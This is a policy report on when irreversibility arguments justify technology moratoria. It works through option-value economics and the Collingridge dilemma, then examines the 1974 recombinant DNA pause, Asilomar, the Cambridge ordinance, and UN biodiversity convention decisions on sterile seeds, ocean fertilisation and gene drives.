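# Irreversibility Arguments for Technology Moratoria: Which Pauses Lasted, and What This Implies for Frontier AI

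## What a moratorium is and how the argument from irreversibility works

A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity. Governments, funding agencies and groups of scientists have declared moratoria on activities including commercial whaling, nuclear tests and human cloning. People who want to halt a new technology often argue that some of its effects would be permanent, so society should learn more before going ahead. Versions of this argument appear in debates over recombinant DNA (the joining of genetic material from different organisms), sterile seeds, ocean fertilisation, gene drives, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, autonomous weapons, heritable editing of human embryos, face surveillance, and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image molecules. They also appear in current calls to pause frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose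 AI models at a given time.

Some of these campaigns won a pause that lasted many years, while others won a pause that ended within months or won none at all. Explaining the difference requires a few terms and a little arithmetic.

### Moratoria, bans and the forms a pause can take

The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where an imperial edict could grant a debtor more time to pay. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, the legal scholars Herzog and Parson (2016) define the modern sense as "a temporary or provisional prohibition of some specified activity". They compared twelve historical moratoria to find out what one on climate engineering might achieve. A moratorium ends at a date or when some condition is met, whereas a ban has no planned end, though in practice people blur the two. Among eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, Herzog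 and Parson found one that was borderline because its ending conditions were so strict or ambiguous, and its proponents used the two words interchangeably.

The drafters of a moratorium must decide what it covers, whom it binds and how it ends. It can end after a set number of years, after an outside event such as a certain rise in global temperature, or by a vote. Agreeing on a halt is often easier than agreeing on what would justify lifting it. In 1982, the parties to the international whaling convention paused commercial whaling until they had made a comprehensive assessment of whale stocks, which was a vague condition. Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* notes that the pause has since become a de facto ban. The essay opposes a moratorium on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, and it argues more broadly that people come to describe moratoria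 as stricter than their actual terms. Whaling supports this claim, though one reason may be specific to whaling, since many opponents thought killing whales was wrong however many there were.

Pauses also differ in how they are enforced. In a voluntary pause, the people who do the work agree to stop, and little except persuasion and reputation holds them to the agreement. The best-known example is the scientists who put off certain recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. States can also pause voluntarily. A paper from GCSP (2024), a security-policy institute in Geneva, defines a moratorium in arms control as "a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities". In a funding pause, a funder stops paying for the work, as the US government did in 2014 for some experiments on dangerous viruses. This does not directly restrict laboratories funded by others. A legal pause rests on a statute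 or regulation and binds everyone within the jurisdiction, but has no force outside it. American states and municipalities now use legal pauses to delay data centre construction, and WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a law firm's note to clients, treats them as a step towards permanent rules.

This report calls a pause durable if it is still in force after five years and most of those able to do the work observe it. Five years is an arbitrary line, but it is longer than most governments and research grants last. The freeze on new territorial claims in Antarctica, which dates from the 1959 treaty, easily meets this definition. Herzog and Parson regard it as crucial to half a century of orderly government and flourishing science on the continent. A pause is converted if standing rules replace it and the work continues under them. Around the turn of the century,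 the European Union stopped authorising new genetically modified crops for several years, though the official position was that no moratorium had ever existed, only the "reasonable attitude of a prudent government". It then wrote new procedures and issued the first approval under them in April 2004. Conversion is not a failure if the people who asked for the pause wanted rules from the start.

It is often hard to establish what supporters of a moratorium wanted. Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose. Some manage risk by giving people time to assess a danger and bring it under control. Some are a partial victory for people who think the activity is wrong whatever its consequences. Others are bargaining tools that stop negotiators from seizing a contested resource during talks. The argument from irreversibility belongs with risk management, where the danger looks "potentially severe,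 weakly understood, and perhaps irreversible". But people who oppose an activity on principle also have good reason to use the argument. They usually lack the support for a ban, and by asking for a moratorium they can recruit people who worry only about risk. Campaigners who warn of irreversible harm may therefore succeed because of a different argument.

### Three kinds of irreversibility

Campaigners use the word "irreversible" for at least three situations, and a pause does different work in each.

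Biological or physical irreversibility means that something released spreads or does damage in a way no later act can undo. The cane toads that Australian sugar growers released in 1935 are still spreading. Irreversibility of knowledge means that nobody can unlearn a method once someone has published it or shown that it works. After August 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, and that fact had been a large part of the secret. Entrenchment means that a technology becomes hard to remove because institutions, budgets and habits come to depend on it. A city whose homes, shops and workplaces are laid out for the private car could give up the car only if it were rebuilt.

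A pause meant to prevent release can allow laboratory work and forbid only release outside the laboratory. If the fear is of the knowledge itself, the experiment or the publication is the irreversible act, so a pause that permits research offers no protection. Entrenchment happens gradually, so a pause has to begin before contracts and routines form around the technology. After that, removing the technology is expensive but still possible.

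None of the three is all-or-nothing. The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects would fade if left alone and how far people could undo them if they tried. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on uncertainty in cost-benefit analysis, makes a similar point about forests. After farmers clear a primary forest, a secondary forest can still grow, and it may look much the same but have a different ecology. People who call a step irreversible usually mean that reversing it would be slow and costly, and that claim can be tested against evidence.

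### Why waiting can be worth more than acting

The economic argument for delay goes back to two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, addressed a complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated uncertain effects as though they were certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions more often than is optimal, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

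What the planner overlooks is option value: the gain from waiting to learn more before taking a step that nobody can reverse. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out with a tract of land that an owner can develop or preserve in each of two periods. Development is permanent. The owner does not know what the land will be worth in the second period, either developed or preserved, but will find out when that period begins. Write B1 and B2 for the benefits in the two periods, 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land, θ for the unknown fact, and E for an average weighted by probability. Then:

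- Developing now is worth B1(1) + E[B2(1, θ)].
- Waiting and learning is worth B1(0) + E[max{B2(0, θ), B2(1, θ)}].
- Waiting without learning is worth B1(0) + max{E[B2(0, θ)], E[B2(1, θ)]}.

The last two expressions differ only in whether the owner chooses a use before or after averaging over the possible futures. An owner who learns can choose the better use in each future, while one who does not learn must choose the single use that is best on average. Choosing after learning never gives a lower average value, and the difference between the two expressions is option value in Fisher's sense. Fisher admits that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" had used the version without learning.

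An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Adopting a technology now brings a gain of 10 in the first period. In the second period, it is equally likely to turn out well, with a gain of 50, or badly, with a loss of 40. Adoption cannot be reversed, and never adopting has a payoff of zero in either case.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, no withdrawal possible | 10 + 25 − 20 | 15 |
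| Wait, learn, adopt only if the technology is good | 25 + 0 | 25 |
| Adopt now, free withdrawal if the technology is bad | 10 + 25 + 0 | 35 |
| Wait, learn nothing, adopt anyway | 25 − 20 | 5 |

Waiting is worth 25 and adoption 15. If the adopter could withdraw, adoption would be worth 35, because the adopter would get the first-period gain and also avoid the loss. The chances and pay-offs are the same in both comparisons, so irreversibility alone makes waiting the better choice.

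The good outcome's pay-off of 25 appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. This leaves the gain from an early start (10) against the loss that a well-informed adopter avoids (half of 40, or 20). With these pay-offs, waiting is better whenever the chance of the bad outcome exceeds one in four. Someone who asks for a pause on these grounds therefore does not need to deny that the technology may bring great benefits, or to show that disaster is likely.

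Economists measure option value in different ways. Fisher defines it as the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without, which is 20 here. The OECD chapter subtracts the value of the best immediate commitment, which gives 25 − 15 = 10, the net advantage of the pause. Under either definition, one can know that an option value exists and still know little about its size. The chapter reviews the few attempts to measure it, including a 2002 study by Bulte and colleagues of tropical forest in Costa Rica. Uncertainty justified more conservation there, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world.

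### When waiting loses its advantage

The example assumes that the probabilities are known, that the good outcome is worth 50 even to someone who starts a period late, that gains and losses are measured in the same unit, and that the future counts as much as the present. A real pause may not meet these assumptions. Economists have relaxed some conditions of this kind. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for delay holds more widely than most had recognised, though it can fail when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. The example also assumes that nobody else acts during the wait and that waiting produces useful information, and these two assumptions matter more for technology.

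Leakage occurs when actors not bound by a pause continue the paused activity elsewhere. Suppose that others deploy the technology during the wait with probability q. If they do, the waiter misses the first-period gain but still lives with the second-period results, which average 5. Waiting is now worth 25(1 − q) + 5q, or 25 − 20q. Its value falls as q rises because the waiter can't prevent the possible disaster if others deploy, though the disaster would be no less severe. At q = ½, waiting is worth 15, the same as adopting at once, and at higher values of q it is worth less.

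Leakage is also unlikely to be random. Just Security argues that states that want to keep deployment open will press for weak terms, refuse to sign, or sign and ignore the agreement, so a moratorium might bind only those already inclined to behave responsibly. Herzog and Parson conclude that a pause has to be collective, because one laboratory that stops alone changes little if the field around it is expanding quickly. The size of q depends partly on whether the activity has a chokepoint, a scarce input such as funding, clinics or chips through which someone can stop the activity.

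The formula assumes the worst case, in which the harm reaches everyone. That assumption fits an organism that spreads across borders and knowledge that a single defector can publish, but it fits entrenchment poorly. If one city comes to depend on a surveillance system, the city next door can still refuse to buy one, and can watch how the first city fares. When harms stay local, leakage may even strengthen the case for waiting, because those who wait can learn from harm that others bear.

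If the decision-maker learns nothing by waiting, the pause in the example is worth 5, a third of the value of acting at once. The OECD chapter says that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Fisher likewise emphasises that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns. The information may also exist but be obtainable only by adopting the technology. Charlier (1997), in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, examines a decision-maker who learns only by making the irreversible commitment, and shows that the advantage of waiting can then disappear. Charlier's example is the release of genetically modified organisms, whose behaviour in the field may be hard to discover any other way.

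Much therefore depends on what a pause allows. Herzog and Parson argue that a moratorium meant to manage risk must cover the dangerous activity without obstructing the research needed to assess it. This is difficult when the dangerous activity is itself research.

### Delay can be irreversible too

Sunstein (2008) raises a more basic difficulty in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Time runs in one direction, so every loss is irreversible in some sense. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can never get the afternoon back. A five-year delay to an oil project in Alaska means the oil will not be available when it otherwise would have been. Holding back therefore causes irreversible losses too, so if irreversibility alone were a reason to hold back, it would also be a reason not to.

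The worked example already accounts for part of this objection, because the waiter gives up the first-period gain of 10. But delay may also permanently reduce the pay-off of a good technology. If starting late cut that pay-off from 50 to 30, waiting would be worth 15, no more than immediate adoption. The OECD chapter finds two irreversibilities in climate policy, since money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered and the warming that builds up while governments hesitate cannot be undone. Some people take irreversibility as a reason to start controls at once, for which Sunstein gives the slogan "act, then learn", while others have taken it as a reason to put off controls until the science is firmer.

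Defenders of precaution reply that the risks of pausing and of proceeding are seldom equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* argues that energy conservation could replace a good number of offshore wells, so drilling poses a risk of catastrophic, irreversible harm on one side, with "no appreciable risk on the other." This is a fair answer where a cheap substitute exists. It is much weaker when the paused technology might itself prevent an irreversible loss, as a new medicine might, because then both choices risk a permanent loss.

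Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, still endorses "paying a premium to freeze the status quo" while information comes in. For a moratorium, that premium is whatever the delay destroys. Sunstein also separates option value from a second meaning of irreversible harm, the loss of something different in kind from anything that might compensate for it, such as a species. Arithmetic like that above handles such losses badly. Sunstein argues that they call for a certain way of thinking about the problem but do not by themselves dictate a policy.

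### Collingridge's dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British writer David Collingridge, bears on when to pause a technology. Control is easy early on, when nobody knows enough about the effects to say what needs controlling, but by the time the effects are plain, the technology has become hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only as people build it into products, deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. Those same steps also entrench the technology. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, attributes the rigidity of mature technologies to entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale.

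This is a problem for the argument from irreversibility. An early pause gives up little and meets few vested interests, but it may also yield little information, as in the case where waiting was worth only 5. A late pause can draw on real experience of the harm, but by then there may be no option left to preserve. The dilemma is most severe for entrenchment. Some biological dangers can be studied before any release, through theory or contained experiments, so an early pause on those can be well informed.

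Collingridge's 1980 book advises preferring decisions that are reversible, corrigible and flexible, because decision-makers work in ignorance and will make mistakes. In the worked example, this means trying to move from the row worth 15 to the row worth 35 by changing the technology, or how it is introduced, so that it can still be withdrawn. A staged trial that can actually be stopped may then do better than a pause. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and who has the power to steer technology, and argues that changes in how science and industry work have put all three in doubt.

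### Questions for each case

Four questions help to show how much any given pause owes to irreversibility, and what it achieved.

It matters whether irreversibility was the main argument for a pause or one of several, because a pause that rested mostly on moral objection, fear of accidents or dislike of a company is weak evidence that warnings of permanent harm persuade governments. It also matters which kind of irreversibility campaigners had in mind, since a halt to releases does not undo the spread of knowledge already published.

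A campaign to pause a technology may win a promise among scientists, a condition on grants, a statute, a non-binding resolution or an outright ban, and newspapers call nearly all of these a moratorium.

Pauses differ in how long they hold and what ends them. Some lapse or collapse, others become standing rules, and a few persist because nobody can agree on the terms for lifting them.

The hardest question to answer is whether the activity stopped, because a pause can stay formally in force for twenty years while the work continues in another country, or while few people want to do it anyway.

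## Recombinant DNA, from the 1974 pause to today's rules

Between July 1974 and February 1975, molecular biologists put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA because nobody knew how dangerous they were. Scientists had never before voluntarily halted work in a new field. People who want to pause other technologies, including frontier AI, have cited this pause as a model ever since.

The worry began in 1971, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join bacterial DNA to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, feared that the hybrid might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg made the hybrid molecule in 1972 but went no further with it. A year later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier method, which in Berg's words "made it possible for anybody to do anything".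 Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine history of the affair, describes Berg taking repeated calls from scientists who wanted materials for alarming experiments and had not thought about the risk. In the summer of 1973, biologists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

### The letter of July 1974

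Berg's committee replied with an open letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 experiments would give bacteria genes for toxins or for antibiotic resistance that their strain did not already carry, or new combinations of resistance genes. Type 2 experiments would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome).

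The eleven signatories asked for much less than the halt to all recombinant DNA research that people often remember the letter as. They wanted scientists to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria, and they left the rest of the field alone. The pause would last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories also proposed an international meeting early the next year to review the situation.

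The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They argued that scientists could not yet tell how dangerous an organism would be and should find out before making it. They feared that new DNA might spread among people, animals and plants, but they did not base their argument on that spread being permanent, and the word "irreversible" does not appear in the letter.

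### Asilomar and the terms for resuming

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether to lift the pause. They had trouble agreeing. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the work to resume with or without guidelines, and complained that nobody could measure the risks. On the last night, lawyers told the scientists they could be personally liable for an accident. The organisers then stayed up drafting a statement, which nearly everyone accepted the next morning. Grace (2015) records in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study of the meeting as a precedent for work on AI risk, that Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against it.

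In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. The physical barriers ranged from laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench to air locks and compulsory showers. The biological barriers were bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could hardly multiply outside a laboratory. The recommendation ended the pause after seven months for most of the deferred work.

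| Experiment | Letter of July 1974 | Asilomar statement, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin genes in bacteria | Defer | Defer |
| New antibiotic resistance | Defer | In human pathogens, allow with moderate- or high-risk containment |
| Animal-virus DNA in bacteria | Defer | Allow with moderate-risk containment, usually in weakened hosts |
| DNA of warm-blooded animals in bacteria | Weigh carefully | Allow with moderate-risk containment, in weakened hosts only |
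| DNA of highly dangerous pathogens | No separate request | Defer |
| Batches over ten litres that make harmful products | No separate request | Defer |

In one respect the terms for resuming were stricter than the pause. Under the 1974 letter, scientists could put mammalian DNA into ordinary *E. coli* after careful thought. After Asilomar they had to use weakened strains, which geneticists were still constructing.

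### Chargaff's argument, and the one NIH followed

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, whose work on DNA's composition helped others find the double helix, argued from irreversibility in a 1976 letter to *Science*. Chargaff wrote that people can stop splitting the atom or visiting the moon, "but you cannot recall a new form of life", and that an engineered bacterium would outlive its maker and its maker's grandchildren. He therefore wanted a moratorium to give Congress time to prohibit the use of any host bacterium native to humans and to make genetic engineering a federal monopoly, perhaps on a single site.

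Chargaff also thought "we shall never know" what the new organisms were doing in the microbial world. A pause has option value only if people learn something during it, so his claim supports a ban rather than a pause.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, followed the reasoning of 1974 in its Guidelines (NIH, 1976). It released them on 23 June 1976 and applied them from that day to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how they worked. The Guidelines assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. EK2 required a strain of *E. coli* weakened so that, on average, only one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

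Crippled strains partly meet Chargaff's objection, because nobody needs to recall an organism that dies out by itself. NIH also banned, for the time being, any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment. Otherwise the Guidelines treated the danger as an estimate that could be revised in light of evidence, and NIH soon lowered it. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, describes the changes. In December 1978 NIH issued a new version with a procedure for amending it. In January 1980 it lowered containment for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a human gut bacterium that served as host in about 80 per cent of studies. In July 1981, five years after Chargaff had asked Congress to forbid the use of human gut bacteria, NIH exempted most experiments with K-12 from the rules.

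The loosening had a limit. In 1981 Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, one of the original signatories, proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. But in February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions that took NIH money.

Very little of the evidence behind these changes came from the pause. NIH did not publish a plan for a risk-assessment programme until April 1979, four years after the pause ended. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the first easing of the rules for *E. coli* to the absence of harm in the experiments themselves. The seven-month pause gave scientists time to design and agree on containment, and they then learned about the danger by doing experiments under those conditions. If one of the early organisms had been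 as dangerous as Chargaff feared, containment would have been the only protection.

### The Cambridge moratorium

On the day NIH released the Guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, talked to the press about Frankenstein. On 7 July 1976 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. *Current Opinion* (1976), by the Boston chapter of the activist group Science for the People, shows that the moratorium covered only experiments at P3 and P4, and that other recombinant work continued at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Later accounts sometimes mistakenly describe it as a halt to all recombinant DNA research in the city.

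The activists wanted a national moratorium on all gene combinations between organisms not known to exchange genes in nature, partly to reassess the dangers "before intellectual and economic investment in the development of this technology grows larger". This is an argument from entrenchment, and they were right that investment would grow. Cambridge Day (2026) reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in the city.

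The council appointed a review board of residents, among them a nun, a physician and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, none of whom had done research in biology. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony. The council extended the moratorium while it waited for the board's report and then considered it. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, in Harvard's student newspaper, reports that Vellucci sought another 90 days in January 1977 and got only 30. The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under safeguards. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci's amendment to ban it completely was defeated.

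On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9 to 0 to pass the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which made the NIH Guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded it. The ordinance barred experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment, and punished violations with a fine of $200 a day and possible closure of the laboratory. The local moratorium had lasted seven months, as long as the scientists' own, and ended in much the same way.

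Some members of Congress proposed a total moratorium until a risk assessment was complete, and others proposed licensing laboratories. None of these bills became law. Berg spent much of 1977 arguing against such measures and found the experience "nightmarish". Bob Neer, who later helped write Cambridge's rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day that residents had taken the scientists' willingness to stop as a sign that the work must be dangerous. Watson called the scientists' moratorium "a silly emotional response".

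### Why scientists complied, and who did not

The National Library of Medicine and Grace both describe the 1974 pause as universally observed. Nobody inspected laboratories, so we can say only that no violation came to light in the open scientific world. That is still an impressive record for a request that carried no penalty.

Compliance was easy to get, in part because the field was small and Cohen and Boyer, who had invented the practical method, were among those asking for the pause. A biologist who ignored them could hardly have published the result without colleagues noticing. The signatories had also asked for a meeting within months, so a laboratory lost little by waiting, and it could still do most recombinant work in the meantime. NIH funded the vast majority of projects, so most researchers had to follow the Asilomar recommendations once NIH made them conditions of funding. Other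 federal agencies adopted the same rules, and most companies followed them voluntarily, perhaps partly because Congress was threatening stricter legislation.

None of this applied to secret weapons laboratories. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Around the time of the Berg letter, it set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation whose main purposes included genetic engineering. Much of the evidence comes from two insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. Both described efforts to make disease agents resistant to antibiotics, the kind of work that came first on the Berg letter's list. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had continued in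 breach of the convention.

This evidence shows that the restraint of the 1970s was among people who published their work. It does not establish that Soviet scientists carried out a deferred experiment during the seven-month pause, since the engineered strains the two men described came later. In June 1982, when Biopreparat was about eight years old, NIH's advisory committee considered adding a prohibition on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. Johnson records that the members decided the 1972 convention already covered the matter.

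The harm from this leakage is uncertain. Grace cites Baltimore's later view that natural organisms remained more promising as weapons than artificial ones. If that is right, the Soviet programme broke the norm but gained little from recombinant DNA.

### What the organisers left off the agenda

Berg and the other organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda at Asilomar. Critics have objected ever since that scientists turned a question about what society wanted into one about laboratory safety, which they were the obvious people to answer. Alex Capron, one of the lawyers there, told the meeting, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments." Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, said on television in 1977 that the issue was whether anyone should do the work at all. Chargaff complained that nearly everyone on the committees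 favored the experiments, and that the agency paying for the research should not also regulate it.

The organisers' defenders can reply that a four-day meeting of biologists had some hope of answering the question of containment, while human genetic engineering was still remote. NIH also brought in outsiders later, when it added fourteen members, six of them non-biologists, to its advisory committee in December 1978. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director, at first doubted that lay members could follow the science, but came to think they had calmed the politics.

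The defenders' best evidence comes from Cambridge, where a board of residents with no stake in the research spent months on the question and reached roughly the scientists' conclusion. But the council, like the Asilomar organisers, had asked about hazards to public health, so the board's verdict does not answer Signer's objection. Asilomar is a reasonable model for handling a laboratory hazard but a poor guide to how a society should decide whether it wants a technology, because the organisers did not try to settle that question.

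### From a seven-month pause to fifty years of rules

By the definitions used here, the 1974 moratorium was a converted pause. It was far too short to count as durable, and the people who asked for it had wanted guidelines from the start. The rules that replaced it have lasted half a century, and in that time nobody has linked a public health crisis to recombinant DNA research.

NIH now intends to replace the Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, contains a draft policy that would cover natural disease agents, toxins and prions as well as genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms. The public had until 19 October to comment, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version. Like the Guidelines, it would be a condition of NIH funding, and it would apply to all biohazard research at any institution that receives that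 funding.

NIH (2026) proposes to let one member of an institution's biosafety committee approve some low-risk genetic work that now requires the whole committee's approval. Institutions would also have to post all their incident reports on a public website. In 1974, the joining of DNA from different organisms was itself the reason for caution. Under the draft, routine gene splicing would get a lighter review, while a wild pathogen would need oversight even if nobody had altered its genes.

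The draft also no longer covers genetically modified plants, some of which need committee approval under the current Guidelines. It defines a biohazard by the risk to human health, so an organism that could spread through the environment without harming people would not count as one.

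## Sterile seeds, ocean fertilisation and gene drives at the UN biodiversity convention

Governments argue about the ecological risks of engineered organisms mainly at the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a 1992 treaty with 196 parties. Campaigners have asked its parties for a pause on seeds engineered to be sterile, on ocean fertilisation, which adds iron to the sea to absorb carbon, and on gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population. The parties restricted sterile seeds in 2000 and ocean fertilisation in 2008, and both decisions still stand. They refused a moratorium on gene drives, the only one of the three technologies that spreads by itself.

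The parties meet about every two years as the Conference of the Parties (COP) and decide by consensus, so a few determined governments can block a proposal. This also makes a pause hard to lift once adopted, because lifting it requires consensus too. COP decisions carry political weight but are generally not legally binding, and the parties cannot punish a government that ignores one. The United States never ratified the treaty.

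### Sterile seeds

In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and a cotton-seed company, Delta and Pine Land, patented a way to make a crop whose seeds will not grow. Engineers give the plant a toxin gene that acts only late in a seed's development, with a stretch of DNA inserted to block it. Before selling the seed, the company soaks it in a chemical that switches on an enzyme, which cuts out the block. The farmer's crop grows normally, but the toxin kills the embryos in its seeds, so the farmer has to buy new seed to plant again. An activist group that later became ETC Group named the technology Terminator.

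Opponents mostly feared what sterile seeds would do to farmers. *Convention on Biological Diversity COP V* (2000), a news report in the conservation journal *Oryx*, describes a debate about food security in the developing world, where many farmers save seed from one harvest to sow the next. This is a worry about entrenchment, because farmers who lose their own seed stocks depend on the seller. Opponents also warned that pollen from the crop could ruin some of a neighbour's seed. That damage could hardly become permanent, since seeds with dead embryos leave no descendants. NIH had reasoned in much the same way when it required crippled bacteria in 1976. Some supporters even recommended sterile seeds as a way to stop other engineered genes from escaping.

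Sterile seeds were a new subject for the convention when its parties met in Nairobi in May 2000, as GRAIN's *Sprouting up* notes, but the parties acted at that meeting. In their published decision, they cited an "absence of reliable data" and recommended that governments approve no field tests until scientific data could justify them. They also recommended that commercial use wait for controlled assessments of the ecological and social effects. The decision does not contain the word "moratorium", though *Oryx* immediately called it one.

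Before the 2006 conference in Curitiba, Brazil, Australia, Canada and New Zealand favoured wording that would let each country judge field tests of sterile seeds case by case. The parties dropped that wording after farmers protested, and reaffirmed their 2000 decision. By then India and Brazil had also written prohibitions into national law, which courts can enforce.

No company has sold seeds of this kind. But Monsanto had publicly promised not to commercialise them while it was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land. It made that promise in October 1999, seven months before the parties met in Nairobi.

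### Ocean fertilisation

In roughly a third of the ocean, microscopic algae have too little iron but plenty of other nutrients. Adding iron sets off a bloom, and when the algae die, some of the carbon they absorbed sinks with them. In the 2000s several companies hoped to sell carbon credits for doing this. Opponents warned that large blooms could strip oxygen from deeper water, favour toxic algae and use up nutrients that marine life elsewhere depends on.

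In Bonn in 2008, the parties adopted a decision that "requests Parties and urges other Governments" (quoted in ETC Group, 2024) to ensure that no ocean fertilisation takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it, including an assessment of the risks, and a global mechanism to control it. The parties exempted only small scientific studies in coastal waters.

Coastal waters generally have enough iron, so an experiment there reveals little about the open ocean. Within weeks, scientific advisers to UNESCO's oceanographic commission objected that restricting experiments to coastal waters was arbitrary and counterproductive. The parties had made better science a condition of lifting the pause but discouraged the experiments most likely to provide it. Herzog and Parson warn against this mistake.

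In January 2009 an Indian-German expedition called LOHAFEX went ahead anyway, sailing to fertilise about 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean, far from any coast. Germany's environment ministry, whose minister had presided over the Bonn conference, objected. The research ministry held up the experiment, asked for independent reviews and then let it proceed. Small crustaceans ate most of the algal bloom and little carbon sank, which was useful evidence against selling carbon credits for ocean fertilisation.

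The largest known breach came in July 2012, when the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, a company owned by the village of Old Massett in British Columbia, put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific, some 300 kilometres off the Canadian coast. The village had voted to spend about 2.5 million Canadian dollars on the scheme, hoping to revive its salmon fishery and sell carbon credits. Russ George, who brought the idea to the village, had earlier run Planktos, a company that planned a similar release near the Galápagos and gave up in early 2008 for lack of money. Officials in Canada, a party to the CBD, opened an investigation and searched the company's offices in 2013, after the iron had been released.

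In 2010, members of two treaties on dumping at sea, the London Convention and its 1996 Protocol, adopted a framework for assessing ocean fertilisation research. Advisers to the Convention on Biological Diversity took note of the framework in draft text from 2012. They also proposed saying that customary international law was an "incomplete basis for global regulation" of geoengineering, but put the sentence in brackets because governments had not agreed on it.

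In October 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment to close the gap. It would let governments permit ocean fertilisation only as legitimate scientific research, after an assessment, and the parties could later extend the amendment to other kinds of marine geoengineering. Unlike the CBD decision, the amendment would be binding, but it enters into force only once two-thirds of the parties accept it. By late 2024 it was still not in force, because only about half a dozen of the more than fifty parties had accepted it.

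The CBD's parties have kept their own moratorium on ocean fertilisation. ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024) reports that at COP16 they reaffirmed by consensus both this moratorium and a broader one from 2010 on climate geoengineering, and urged governments to ensure that both are implemented.

### Gene drives

A parent normally has an equal chance of passing on either of its two copies of a gene. A gene drive raises the chance that offspring inherit the copy that carries it. In the most common design, the drive includes instructions for an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. An animal that inherited one copy of the drive then has two, so nearly all its offspring inherit it.

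If mating is random, the copying never fails and the drive does its carriers no harm, a drive that starts in 1 per cent of gene copies will be in 47 per cent after six generations and more than 99 per cent after nine. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay near 1 per cent. The drive spreads this fast because an animal passes on a drive-free copy only if both of its own copies are drive-free. If *q* is the share of copies without the drive, the probability of this is *q*², so the share falls from *q* to *q*² in each generation.

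In practice, gene drives spread less smoothly, and some are designed to harm the population that carries them. In September 2018, researchers at Imperial College London reported a drive that sterilises female malaria mosquitoes and wiped out caged populations within eleven generations.

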